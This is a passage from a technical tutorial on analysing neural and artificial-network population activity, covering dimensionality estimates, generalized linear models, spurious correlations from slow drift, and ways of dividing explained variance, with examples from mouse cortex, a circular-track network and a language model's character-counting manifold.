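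$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

If the true dimensionality is 100, a recording of 60 neurons with 10,000 rows gives an estimate of about 37. Recording for longer barely changes this, because the error comes mainly from the small number of neurons. In an artificial network the analyst has every unit, so only the rows are a sample. But the rule assumes independent rows, and successive time steps are nearly identical, so 10,000 steps are worth fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

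The usual formula is biased because it includes terms in which the same row or unit appears twice. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator averages only over terms in which all rows and units are different. A version for fully observed networks corrects only for repeated rows.

Noise raises the participation ratio. If noise adds equal variance in all 128 directions, totaling half the ring's variance, the ring's participation ratio rises from 4.1 to 8.8. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for transformers when each row of the table is an average over many contexts. The noise left in the averages varied greatly between the trained models being compared, so differences in noise could be mistaken for differences in dimensionality. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between them. Noise that is independent between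 the halves averages out. Chun and colleagues use two repeated trials in a similar way.

### The circular-track network and mouse cortex

Voigts and colleagues measured the correlation dimension of their artificial network and their mouse recordings. They first reduced the data to 20 principal components. For the network, they picked 1,000 hidden states at random and counted the neighbours of each within a range of radii, the largest ten times the smallest. The slope of the straight part of the log-log plot, which estimates the dimension, was about 3. For the retrosplenial cortex, they used 500 starting points, and the slope was about 5.4. They also compared the cortical data with shuffled data and found around six significant components.

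A dimension of 3 is low for 128 units but plausible for this task. The three dimensions could be position, velocity and a variable that distinguishes the competing hypotheses, though the number alone doesn't identify them. A plot of three principal components may still distort the hidden states, because three coordinates on a curved manifold can require many more than three components, as the ring's single coordinate required more than one.

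Voigts and colleagues use these results to argue that activity in the cortex is constrained enough to work as a dynamical system like the one in the network. The results are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence that the two compute alike. The estimates of 3 and 5.4 are far apart, since doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 8 in one case and by 42 in the other. They also aren't directly comparable. The mice moved around a two-dimensional arena, while the simulated animal ran on a one-dimensional track. The recordings covered only 50 to 90 neurons and contained noise, which can raise the estimate. Voigts and colleagues smoothed the firing rates to keep only changes slower than 0.5 Hz, which can lower it.

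Even equal dimensions would be weak evidence that two systems solve the same problem. With 50 to 90 units, the tuned ring would also produce six significant components, although it encodes only position. One of Kanitscheider and Fiete's 2016 networks was trained only to locate itself in a single familiar room, and its states had a dimension of 5.5. Another also had to recognize which of 100 rooms it was in, yet its states had a dimension of 5.6. Both values are close to the figure for mouse cortex. A third network, trained to cope with new rooms, reached 8.5.

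Voigts and colleagues do not match particular states of the network to states of the brain. They say they recorded too few neurons for that, and that the mice moved too freely and varied too much from trial to trial. Their case for a shared mechanism depends more on other findings, such as the separation of trials with different histories.

### Counting characters along a curve

A language model can spread one quantity over several components. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no indication of how many characters each contains. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width and determine whether the next word fits.

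The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's hidden states (the vector that each layer takes as input and adds to) for each character count from 1 to 150. PCA showed that the averages lie along a twisting curve and that six components capture 95% of their variance. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, since the count alone determines the position along it. The 95% refers only to variation among the averages, and the hidden states also vary with everything else about the text.

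Linear regression alone would not have revealed the curve. It predicted the count from the hidden state with an R² of 0.985, but a regression can fit this well whenever the count increases steadily along one direction, even if the hidden states curve in other directions.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 classifiers, or probes, one for each count. Each probe's response peaks near its own count, falls off on either side, and rises again further away, a pattern they call "ringing". The tuned ring shows how ringing arises. With $\sigma = 15°$ and all components included, the similarity between two centred states (their inner product) falls as they move apart and then levels off at −0.17 times its peak value. With only the first six components, it falls to −0.37 at 80°, climbs back to −0.12 at 130° and falls again, because the omitted components are the faster waves that would have cancelled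 these swings. Gurnee and colleagues make the same argument with a circle of 150 points reduced to five dimensions. They also found that sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in the real curve than principal components do for the same number of dimensions.

The proposed explanation for the bends is that they keep the counts distinguishable while using few dimensions. Placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. Transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states to a standard length, which removes much of the benefit of long vectors. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A rippling curve keeps neighbouring counts apart at similar vector lengths in only six. Consistent with this explanation, the number of characters remaining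 in the line has a smaller range, and two components hold 92% of the variance among its averages.

The bend also lets the model use an inner product to detect when a line is nearly full. Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width. Each count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so their inner product is large when the count is just below the width. If the counts lay on a straight line, a linear operation could only stretch them or reverse their order, and the inner product would have no peak at the right distance.

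To test whether the model relies on the six dimensions, the researchers first removed the part of the hidden state in the leading components at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

In a more precise test, they used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and had no room for the next word, "aluminum". In three early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average state for the true character count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the state was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

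## Generalized linear models of units and components

A unit in the circular-track network may respond to position, speed and a recent landmark at once, and a plot of principal components doesn't show which of these changed the hidden state. A generalized linear model (GLM) predicts the unit's activity from the task variables and gives each variable its own weight. A regression from task variables to activity is called an encoding model.

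### Distribution, linear predictor and link

A GLM has three parts. The response distribution describes how observations scatter around their expected value $\mu$. For spike counts the usual choice is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The linear predictor is a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors at time step $t$:

$$\eta_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{t1} + \beta_2 x_{t2} + \dots$$

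The link function $g$ relates the mean $\mu_t$ to the linear predictor $\eta_t$ through $g(\mu_t) = \eta_t$. With a Gaussian distribution and the identity link, $\mu_t = \eta_t$, and the GLM is ordinary linear regression.

Spike counts can't be negative, so their usual link is the logarithm, which makes $\mu_t = e^{\eta_t}$. Adding to the sum $\eta_t$ then multiplies the expected count $\mu_t$. For example, if a visible landmark has a weight of 0.4 and running has a weight of 0.7, a neuron that averages 2 spikes per time bin with neither present will average $2e^{0.4 + 0.7} \approx 6$ with both.

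| Condition | $\eta$ | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Landmark | 1.09 | 2.98 |
| Running | 1.39 | 4.03 |
| Both | 1.79 | 6.01 |

The landmark multiplies the response by $e^{0.4} = 1.49$ and running multiplies it by $e^{0.7} = 2.01$, so together they multiply it by 3.00. If the two effects added instead, the last count would be 5.01. In a tanh unit with the same two weights and no constant term, the landmark alone gives 0.38, running alone gives 0.60, and both give 0.80, which is less than the sum of the two separate responses.

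The link function affects whether two variables appear to interact. If their effects on a unit's mean activity multiply, the model needs no interaction term under a log link but needs one under an identity link. An analyst who reports that a unit "combines landmark and speed" should therefore say on which scale it does so.

For a yes-or-no response, the usual link is the log of the odds. Berg (2025), in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, trained agents to survive in a grid world with food, water and predators, and used this link to model whether an agent returned to a food patch it had visited before. A weight of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 2.01, which would raise a 50% chance of return to 67%. Agents were less likely to return to a patch where they had eaten a lot, probably because they had used up the food. They were more likely to return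 to one where they had drunk, since the water doesn't run out. They were also more likely to return when their own estimate of their position was poor. Hunger and predator sightings had no significant effect. Berg did not fit GLMs to the agent's units, but used a regression to predict position from the hidden state rather than the reverse.

### Choosing a model for artificial units

The activations of an artificial unit are not counts. They are real numbers, and their range depends on the unit's activation function.

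The analyst wants to know how a tanh unit depends on position or speed. No exact formula gives this dependence, because the unit's input doesn't include position and two runs through the same place can arrive with different previous states. The unit's update rule does have the form of a GLM without noise, but its predictors are the 80 current inputs and the 128 previous hidden activations. Regressing the artanh of the unit's activations on these predictors would recover the trained weights, as long as the columns vary independently enough to tell the weights apart. The analyst doesn't need this regression, because the weights are already on file.

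The network has no internal randomness, so every error of a GLM fitted to task variables comes from something the GLM leaves out or gets wrong, such as the path taken, the noise in the velocity input or the link function.

Tanh is close to a straight line near zero, so linear regression works well for a unit whose activation stays between about −0.5 and 0.5. For a unit that spends much of its time near −1 or 1, linear regression can predict values outside that range, and a model with $\mu = \tanh(\eta)$, fitted by least squares, is better. Rescaling the activations to run from 0 to 1 and fitting a logistic curve gives the same family of predictions, because tanh is a stretched and shifted logistic function.

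A rectified unit outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so taking logs of its activations fails at the zeros. This problem arises in the non-negative versions of their network that Voigts and colleagues also trained. One solution is to fit a logistic model of whether the unit is active and a second model of how active it is when it is. A Poisson model with a log link can also give reasonable predictions of the mean, but its significance tests are meaningless here. Multiplying all the activations by 10 multiplies every difference in log-likelihood by 10, so an arbitrary choice of scale determines which effects are "significant".

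Principal component scores are unbounded and can be positive or negative, so linear regression is the obvious choice. A score is a weighted sum of unit activations, so without a penalty, its regression weights are the same weighted sum of the units' regression weights. In the four-row example with two units, speed has a regression weight of 0.24 for unit 1 and −0.32 for unit 2. The first component is (−0.53, 0.85), so its regression weight for speed is −0.53 × 0.24 − 0.85 × 0.32 = −0.40. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so only the relative signs of its regression weights are meaningful.

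### A design matrix for two landmarks

The design matrix is the table of predictors, with one row per time step. For the circular-track network, a reasonable version has 23 columns:

| Predictor | Columns |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Position: cosine and sine of the angle | 2 |
| Speed, and velocity with its sign | 2 |
| Landmark encounter, now and 1 to 5 steps ago | 6 |
| Landmark absent where one was possible, now and 1 to 5 steps ago | 6 |
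| Phase: LM1, LM2 | 2 |
| Position × phase | 4 |

The cosine and sine columns for position together describe one broad hump. With weights of 0.3 and 0.4, activity peaks 0.5 above the middle, at 53°. This shape is too simple for many units. For the 30° tuning curves of the ring example, the two columns would capture only 64% of the variance, and adding the cosine and sine of twice the angle would raise this to 92%. Alternatively, the analyst can divide the track into bins, for example 18 bins of 20°, and give each its own column. Bins can fit any shape but need more data. The analyst also has to choose between the animal's true position and the network's estimate of it, because in LM2 the hidden state follows the estimate, which can be wrong.

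**Landmark encounters.** An encounter column contains a 1 at the step when the animal meets a landmark and 0 elsewhere. Each delayed copy shifts this column down by one more step. The six weights give the unit's average response over the half-second after an encounter. Voigts and colleagues handled encounters more simply when they calculated tuning curves, by leaving out all steps with landmark input.

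Non-encounters, where the animal passes a possible landmark location and finds nothing, should have their own columns in the design matrix. Voigts and colleagues found that non-encounters shifted activity in mouse cortex, but differently from encounters.

LM0, the phase before the first landmark, is the baseline and has no column. If all three phases had columns, these would always add up to the constant column, and the weights would not be uniquely determined.

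**Interactions.** An interaction column is the product of two other columns, and it lets the effect of position differ between phases. If the weights are 0.1 for the cosine, 0.1 for its product with LM1 and 0.5 for its product with LM2, the cosine's total effect is 0.1 in LM0, 0.2 in LM1 and 0.6 in LM2. Voigts and colleagues found that the network's units had shallower average tuning curves in LM1 than in LM2, so a model of those units needs interaction terms.

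The curves are shallow because the GLM predicts the average of two levels of activity. In LM1, a unit's activity at a given position often clusters around two values across trials, because the network still represents two candidate positions. If a unit is at 0.8 in half the trials and −0.4 in the other half, the GLM predicts 0.2, a value the unit rarely takes. A histogram of the errors at one position would show the two clusters, and adding the distance travelled since the first landmark as a predictor might explain them.

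The first steps of a trial provide a check on the generalized linear model. The network starts at a random position and, until a landmark is due, receives no input that depends on where it started, so any position effect in these steps is a false positive.

### Fitting the weights and testing them

Fitting means finding the weights under which the recorded data are most probable, that is, the ones that maximize the log-likelihood $\ell$. With many columns, the fit starts to follow accidents of the sample. A penalty counteracts this by making large weights costly. The L1 penalty, or lasso, maximizes

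$$\ell(\beta) - \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The ridge penalty uses the squares of the weights instead. For uncorrelated predictors on a common scale, an L1 penalty that reduces a weight of 0.30 to 0.20 reduces a weight of 0.06 to exactly 0. A ridge penalty that makes the same change to the first weight leaves the second at 0.04. L1 therefore produces shorter lists of predictors, but a zero doesn't prove that a variable is irrelevant, particularly if a correlated variable has taken its place. Both penalties depend on the units of measurement, so the columns should have a common scale.

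The analyst chooses $\lambda$ and evaluates the model using data not used in the fit. These data should be whole trials, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical. In Berg's thesis, a regression trained on a random 75% of the time steps of one episode and tested on the remaining 25% appeared to predict the agent's position 1,000 steps into the past or future. But every test step had close neighbours in the training set, so the regression only had to interpolate. When Berg instead trained on many episodes and tested on the last quarter of each, the predictions for distant times were no better than chance, as they should be, and only those within about 100 steps remained informative.

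A common score for the held-out trials is the deviance explained. A model's deviance $D$ is twice the gap between its log-likelihood and that of a perfect fit. For Poisson counts,

$$D = 2\sum_t \left[ y_t \ln\frac{y_t}{\mu_t} - (y_t - \mu_t) \right]$$

The deviance explained is $1 - D_{\text{model}}/D_{\text{constant}}$, where $D_{\text{constant}}$ is the deviance of a model that predicts the same value everywhere. If the held-out counts in the four conditions of the first table are 1, 4, 4 and 7, the table's predictions have a deviance of 1.08 and a constant prediction of 4 has a deviance of 5.06, so the model explains 79% of the deviance. For a Gaussian response, this score equals R². The score can be negative on held-out data.

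To test one variable, the analyst compares two nested models, where the larger contains all the predictors of the smaller plus the ones in question. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2(\ell_{\text{large}} - \ell_{\text{small}})$$

If the extra predictors have no effect, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra weight. For example, if adding the four position-by-phase columns raises the log-likelihood by 6, $\Lambda$ is 12 and p is 0.017.

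This calculation assumes that errors at different time steps are independent, but they aren't when the hidden state changes slowly. If each observation appears ten times in the table, every log-likelihood difference is ten times too large. The true $\Lambda$ in the example would then be 1.2, with a p-value of 0.88.

A large number of time steps also makes trivial effects statistically significant. Berg compared individual units across 8,002 time steps and calculated that any correlation above 0.022 would be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.022 explains 0.05% of the variance, and the threshold calculation again assumes independent samples. Because data from artificial networks are so easy to generate, the size of an effect on held-out trials is a better guide than its p-value.

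### Separating position from what the animal sees

Even a good fitting procedure can't separate variables that always change together. In most environments an animal's position determines what it sees, so a neuron that responds only to a striped wall will look like one that responds to the wall's location. *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations* (Morimoto, Fournier and Saleem, 2025) dealt with this by designing the environment and the GLM together.

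Their mice ran on a wheel through a 200 cm virtual corridor. Two landmarks, a grating and a plaid pattern, alternated along it, and each appeared twice. The same view therefore occurred at two positions, so a neuron that responded differently at the two must have been responding to something besides the view. The background texture repeated every 52 cm, out of step with the landmarks, which were 40 cm apart. On 8% of trials the second and third landmarks swapped places, and on another 16% one landmark was missing, so the view at a given position could differ between trials.

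The model was a Poisson GLM with a log link. It described the visual scene by angle from the mouse's line of travel, in 5° steps, because neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a limited part of the visual field. For each neuron, a search found the best 80° window and the best delay between stimulus and response. With the 52 cm texture, the model had 396 visual predictors. It also had 10 speed predictors and divided position into 2 cm bins, except in the last 6 cm of the corridor, where the view of the end wall almost completely determined position.

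Morimoto and colleagues fitted the model with an L1 penalty, holding out a tenth of the trials at a time. They first fitted it with vision and speed, then used the chi-squared rule to test whether adding position improved the prediction of the held-out trials. Position also had to supply at least 1% of the full model's improvement over a constant firing rate. This second criterion was useful because the chi-squared rule strictly applies only to unpenalized models scored on the data they were fitted to.

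They set this threshold with simulated neurons whose true effects they knew. Half of the 2,444 neurons had a position effect that was a single peak, a repeating pattern or a ramp. The other half responded only to vision and speed. The procedure detected 48% of the position effects and wrongly reported a position effect in fewer than 1% of the neurons that had none. The shapes it recovered were close to the true ones, but it usually underestimated the size of the effects, mostly near the landmarks.

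In the simulations, detection depended heavily on the corridor's design. Without the swaps and omissions, the procedure found only 33% of the position effects at the same false-positive limit. When the texture repeated every 104 cm instead of every 52 cm, the detection rate fell to 16%, with fewer repetitions to compare and about twice as many predictors to fit. Fast visual responses also made detection worse. With delays below 100 ms, the position estimates more often contained leftover visual responses, because the model relies partly on the delay to separate visual responses from position effects.

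In recordings from seven mice, 76 of 367 neurons (21%) passed both tests. Position accounted for about 7% of the explainable response in these neurons, often with several peaks along the corridor. Some recordings used the longer texture, and in simulations with the same mix of textures, the detection rate was about 31%. Morimoto and colleagues infer that the true share could be up to three times as high, or around two thirds of the neurons. This estimate is much less certain than the 21% because it assumes that the simulated effects were about as strong as the real ones.

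The procedure was less successful with neurons that respond specifically to a missing landmark. It found only 27% of these in the simulations because, in the model, the background exposed by the landmark's absence could often account for the response.

### Test environments for artificial agents

The same approach works for a trained network, and the experimenter has more freedom. In the fixed layout of the circular track, landmark encounters happen only near 0° and 120°. The encounter columns and the position columns therefore overlap, and no amount of extra data from that layout will fix it. Rotating the layout between trials makes encounters happen at every position. Withholding the landmark input on some passes creates visits to the same position without an encounter. (Swapping the landmarks would do nothing, since they are identical.)

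Morimoto and colleagues kept their manipulations rare because a mouse that meets too many altered corridors may start treating them as a different place. A trained network's weights don't change during testing, but its hidden state can still adapt. For instance, the network of Low and colleagues switches to another ring of states when it infers a new context. An input that never occurred in training may also push a network into states it would otherwise never visit. Rotating the landmarks is safe for the circular-track network because it was trained on random layouts. It was never trained with landmarks missing, so an analyst who removes them should check that the position estimate still behaves sensibly.

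The most transferable part of the method is the simulation with known answers. Before fitting real units, an analyst can use the actual design matrix to simulate units with and without a position effect, then count how many of each the procedure reports as having one. This takes minutes and shows whether a negative result is informative. At a detection rate of 16%, failing to find a position effect in a unit is very weak evidence that it has none.

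### Slow signals that agree by chance

Even a well-designed matrix doesn't prevent spurious correlations between signals that drift slowly. A neuron whose firing rises over an hour will correlate with anything else that rises or falls over that hour. In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported, as a joke with a serious purpose, that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, published in The Transmitter, introduces the problem with his example.

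The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two independent random walks averages zero, but its variance is about 0.241 (a standard deviation of 0.49), however long the walks are. One walk therefore "explains" 24% of the other's variance on average. More data doesn't help, because a long random walk looks just like a short one when rescaled, with a few large swings dominating both, while the threshold for significance keeps falling. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that rank correlations have the same problem. With 2,000 time steps, the standard test for Spearman's rank correlation rejects independence whenever the correlation is beyond ±0.044, but the correlation's actual standard deviation is close to 0.47. As the walks get longer, the chance of a false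 positive approaches 100%. Shuffling the time steps of one walk to get a reference distribution also fails, for the same reason it sets the cut-off too low in parallel analysis.

Signals that fluctuate slowly around a fixed level are a less extreme case. If two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive steps, 2,000 steps are equivalent to about 100 independent ones by a standard approximation. Correlations of up to ±0.19 between the series can then easily arise by chance. More data does help in this case, as long as the analyst counts the equivalent number of independent steps.

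The problem has cast doubt on a prominent finding in neuroscience. Many experiments had reported neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, whose firing tracks the value of an action, meaning the reward an animal expects from it. These values change slowly as the animal learns. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates followed random walks and regressed them on the values from an unrelated simulated experiment. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced about 10%. It also identified 42% of simulated neurons that did encode a value, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

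Real neurons gave similar results. When their activity was regressed on the same irrelevant values, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats were misclassified as action-value neurons. Doubling the number of blocks in the experiment did not reduce the false positives.

An artificial network with fixed weights has no electrode drift or fatigue, but its units can still correlate with position by chance. Position on the track is the running total of a randomly varying velocity, so it is close to a random walk, and a unit that accumulates any other input over a trial will drift in much the same way. Drift is less of a problem in Morimoto and colleagues' corridor, where the mouse passes through every position again on each trial and drift over the whole session largely averages out. However, their simulated neurons had no such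 drift, so the false-positive rate of under 1% does not account for false positives that drift might cause.

### Remedies that work and remedies that don't

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared ten possible remedies on simulated data. The simulations used ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials to predict an unrelated variable. In one version the variable switched between two values in blocks, and in the other it drifted continuously. The table gives the share of simulations with a false positive, which for cross-validation means that the neurons improved predictions of held-out trials.

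| Method | Block variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, runs of consecutive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Cross-validation, predicting only later trials | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Cross-validation guards against overfitting, but a chance agreement between two slow signals can extend from the training trials into the test trials. Splitting a single episode chronologically, as Berg did, therefore does not fully protect against this problem. Training across many episodes helps, because a chance agreement in one is unlikely to recur in the others with the same weights.

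Several ways of generating comparison data failed because they made the signals less smooth. Moving the end of a recording to the front creates a jump where the original end meets the original start. Randomizing the phases of the recording's Fourier components spreads the mismatch between its start and end over the whole series as fast fluctuations. Both changes make the data predict worse than the original for reasons unrelated to the question. Removing the drift first, with a model that predicts each value from the one before, also left too many false positives, because the model captured only part of the drift.

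Three methods held up:

- **Pseudosessions.** If the experimenter generated the task variable at random, the same procedure can generate thousands of alternatives. The analyst refits the model to each one. The result is significant if the real variable fits better than, say, 95% of them.
- **Session permutation.** If the variable came from the animal, the analyst pairs the neural data from each session with the behaviour from another session. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which allow 120 pairings.
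- **Linear shift.** With only one session, the analyst compares the middle part of the task variable with the simultaneous activity and with the activity slightly earlier and later. The simultaneous activity has to fit best. This requires one of the two signals to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't depend on the time since the session began.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a permutation test across sessions to recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of regions that includes the striatum. The standard analysis had labelled 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, but the permutation test labelled only 3.6%. The permutation test is less sensitive, but not by nearly enough to explain this drop. In simulations, it found 29% of the true action-value neurons, while the standard analysis found 42%. A later reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action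 values*, accepts that slow fluctuations make the claim hard to prove but defends the existence of action-value signals.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also proposed an experiment that avoids the problem. It mixes the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a cue for each, instead of keeping them fixed for a whole block. In a simulation of this design, regression on the reward probabilities found 59% of the true action-value neurons and misclassified random-walk neurons no more often than chance. Regression on the estimated values still failed, because those values change slowly even when the trials are mixed.

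For the circular-track network, every trial can count as a session. The experimenter resets the hidden state and draws a new starting point and new velocities for each trial, so different trials are independent. All trials have 100 steps, so the hidden states of one can easily be paired with the task variables of another. Because the phases come in the same order in every trial, a unit that merely rises with time will correlate with phase in the mismatched pairs too, and the test automatically allows for this.

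Passing the test shows that a unit is related to the run, but not which aspect of the run it is related to. Velocity affects both the hidden state and the position, and mismatching the trials breaks both connections at once. Harris points out that neither pseudosessions nor session permutation can test for an effect of one variable beyond that of another. With a simulated network, one can avoid this problem by running the same velocities, with the same noise, from a different starting point. The hidden states are identical until one of the runs meets a landmark, so velocity alone can't account for any later difference.

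Testing is harder with an agent that chooses its own movements, such as Berg's forager. What it sees depends on what it did before, so a new random sequence of observations would not fit its actions. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions. These tests still require the experimenter to randomize something, which is easy in a simulated world. For example, the experimenter can randomize whether a landmark is present each time the agent approaches it.

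## Dividing explained variance among task variables

When an analyst reports that position explains 40% of the variance in a network's hidden state, that figure could be the variance position explains by itself, the drop in explained variance when the analyst removes position from the full model, or something in between. These figures generally agree only when position is uncorrelated with the other predictors. The percentage also depends on whether the analyst computes total variance from single time steps or from averages, and on how the analyst combines the units.

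### Unique and shared variance

Comparing nested models shows how much of the explained variance only one predictor can supply. Let $R^2_P$ be the explained variance with position alone, $R^2_L$ with landmarks alone and $R^2_{PL}$ with both. Then

$$U_P = R^2_{PL} - R^2_L, \qquad U_L = R^2_{PL} - R^2_P, \qquad C = R^2_P + R^2_L - R^2_{PL}$$

$U_P$ and $U_L$ are the unique variances of position and landmarks, and $C$ is the shared variance. The three add up to $R^2_{PL}$. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses the same formulas to compare two sets of language features as predictors of brain activity, but replaces R² with squared correlations on held-out data.

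Suppose a unit's response is the sum of a position signal, a landmark signal and independent noise, each with a variance of 1, and the two signals are correlated at 0.8. The sum of the signals has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, so the response has a variance of 4.6. The covariance of either signal with the response is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so either one alone explains 1.8²/4.6, or about 70%, of the response's variance.

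| Quantity | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Both predictors | 78% |
| Position alone | 70% |
| Landmarks alone | 70% |
| Unique to position | 8% |
| Unique to landmarks | 8% |
| Shared | 63% |

(The last three add up to 78% before rounding.)

Both signals enter the response with a weight of 1, so position's unique share is only 8% because it is correlated with the landmark signal, not because its effect is weak. Predicting the position signal from the landmark signal leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its variance unexplained, which is 8% of the response's total variance of 4.6. If the correlation were 0.95, the unique share would be 2% with the same weights. Lowering the correlation, as Morimoto and colleagues did with their landmark swaps, raises the unique share.

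In the four-row example from the circular track, speed alone predicted unit 1 with an R² of 0.9, and the number of landmarks seen alone predicted it with an R² of 0.73. Together they reached 0.92, so 19% of the variance is unique to speed, 2% is unique to landmarks and 71% is shared.

On held-out trials, a useless predictor can make the larger model slightly worse, so a unique share can come out a little below zero.

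### Order of entry and Shapley averaging

Some analyses add predictors one at a time and credit each with the increase in R². The result can depend on which predictor is added first, and the data give no reason to choose one order over another. In the worked case, position gets 70% and landmarks 8% if position is added first, and the two percentages swap if landmarks are added first.

Shapley averaging takes the mean increase in R² over all possible orders of adding the predictors. With two predictors, each gets its unique variance plus half the shared variance, which is 39% here. The shares always add up to the R² of the full model.

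Shapley averaging assumes that predictors that could supply the same variance deserve equal credit for it. Suppose instead that the response is twice the position signal plus noise, and the landmark signal has no effect. Position alone explains 80% of the variance, and landmarks alone explain 51% because the two signals are correlated. The landmarks' unique share is zero, but Shapley averaging still gives them 26%.

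The result also depends on how many predictors the analyst lists. In the first worked case, duplicating the landmark column lowers position's share from 39% to 29% and gives the two copies a combined 50%. The analyst should therefore treat all the columns that describe one variable, such as the six for landmark encounters in the circular-track design matrix, as one block.

These choices can change a ranking in real data. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) divides the variance of a word vector that the language model T5 computes from descriptions of two coloured shapes. The table adds a Shapley column calculated from the paper's figures.

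| Factor | Alone | Unique | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of second object | 58% | 44% | 51% |
| Shape of first object | 19% | 5% | 12% |
| Spatial relation between them | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The first object's shape explains more variance than the spatial relation when each is considered alone, less when only unique variance is counted, and the same amount after Shapley averaging. The two objects always have different shapes, so knowing the first shape narrows down the second. The spatial relation doesn't overlap with either shape, so its share is the same under all three methods.

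### When shared variance is negative

The shared variance becomes negative if the response in the worked case is instead the position signal minus the landmark signal, plus noise. The difference between the signals has a variance of only 0.4, and the response has a variance of 1.4. The two predictors together explain 29% of the response variance, but either one alone explains just 3%. The unique shares are 26% each, and the shared variance is 3% + 3% − 29% = −23%.

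This is called suppression. Most of what the position signal contributes to the response is cancelled by the landmark signal, and the relationship appears only when the model contains both. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the formula for the weight of one predictor when all variables have a variance of 1:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_{Y1} - r_{Y2}\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

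Here $r_{Y1}$ and $r_{Y2}$ are the predictors' correlations with the response, and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. If these are 0.17, −0.17 and 0.8, the weight is 0.85, five times the weight position would have as the only predictor.

Three predictors divide the explained variance into seven parts: three unique, three shared by a pair and one shared by all. In *Emotion and expertise*, three musical cues explain 83% of the variance in listeners' ratings of how positive a piece sounds. The largest part, 34% of the total variance, is shared by the rate of notes and the mode (major or minor). Two parts are negative, about −2% each. Negative parts this small barely affect the interpretation, but a pie chart can't show them.

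*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression can inflate the joint model's explained variance and lead to overestimates of unique variance. In the example with the minus sign, the 26% correctly measures the explained variance lost when position is removed from the model, but this does not mean that position could explain 26% of the variance without the landmark signal.

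### Marginalisation in balanced designs

Shared variance disappears if every combination of the task variables occurs equally often. The analyst can then split the variance by averaging, a procedure called marginalisation. Let $m_{pc}$ be the average hidden state at position $p$ in phase $c$, and write it as

$$m_{pc} = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_c + \gamma_{pc}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. Averaging over phases and subtracting $\mu$ gives $\alpha_p$, the main effect of position. Averaging over positions in the same way gives $\beta_c$, the main effect of phase. The interaction, $\gamma_{pc}$, is what remains after subtracting $\mu$ and both main effects.

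For example, suppose one unit has these average activations:

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| LM2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The overall average is 0.3. The averages for the two positions are 0.1 and 0.5, so the effect of position is ±0.2. The averages for the two phases are 0.2 and 0.4, so the effect of phase is ±0.1. The main effects predict 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, reading along the rows, and the interaction is the remaining difference of ±0.1 between each actual value and its prediction. The variances due to position, phase and the interaction are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to the total of 0.06. Position therefore accounts for 67% of the variance, and phase and the interaction for 17% each.

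The split is exact because $\alpha_p$ averages to zero over positions, $\beta_c$ over phases and $\gamma_{pc}$ over either. The product of any two different parts therefore averages to zero over the table, so the parts have no covariance. In an unbalanced table, these products no longer average to zero. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, give an example with two variables that affect one unit each. With equal numbers of data points in all four combinations, the units are uncorrelated. With 10 points in two combinations and 100 in the other two, their correlation is 0.8.

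The usual remedy is to average within each combination, then weight all combinations equally. This fails if a combination never occurs. On the circular track, an animal at a landmark has by definition met one, so it can't be in LM0, and an analysis of position by phase has to leave LM0 out.

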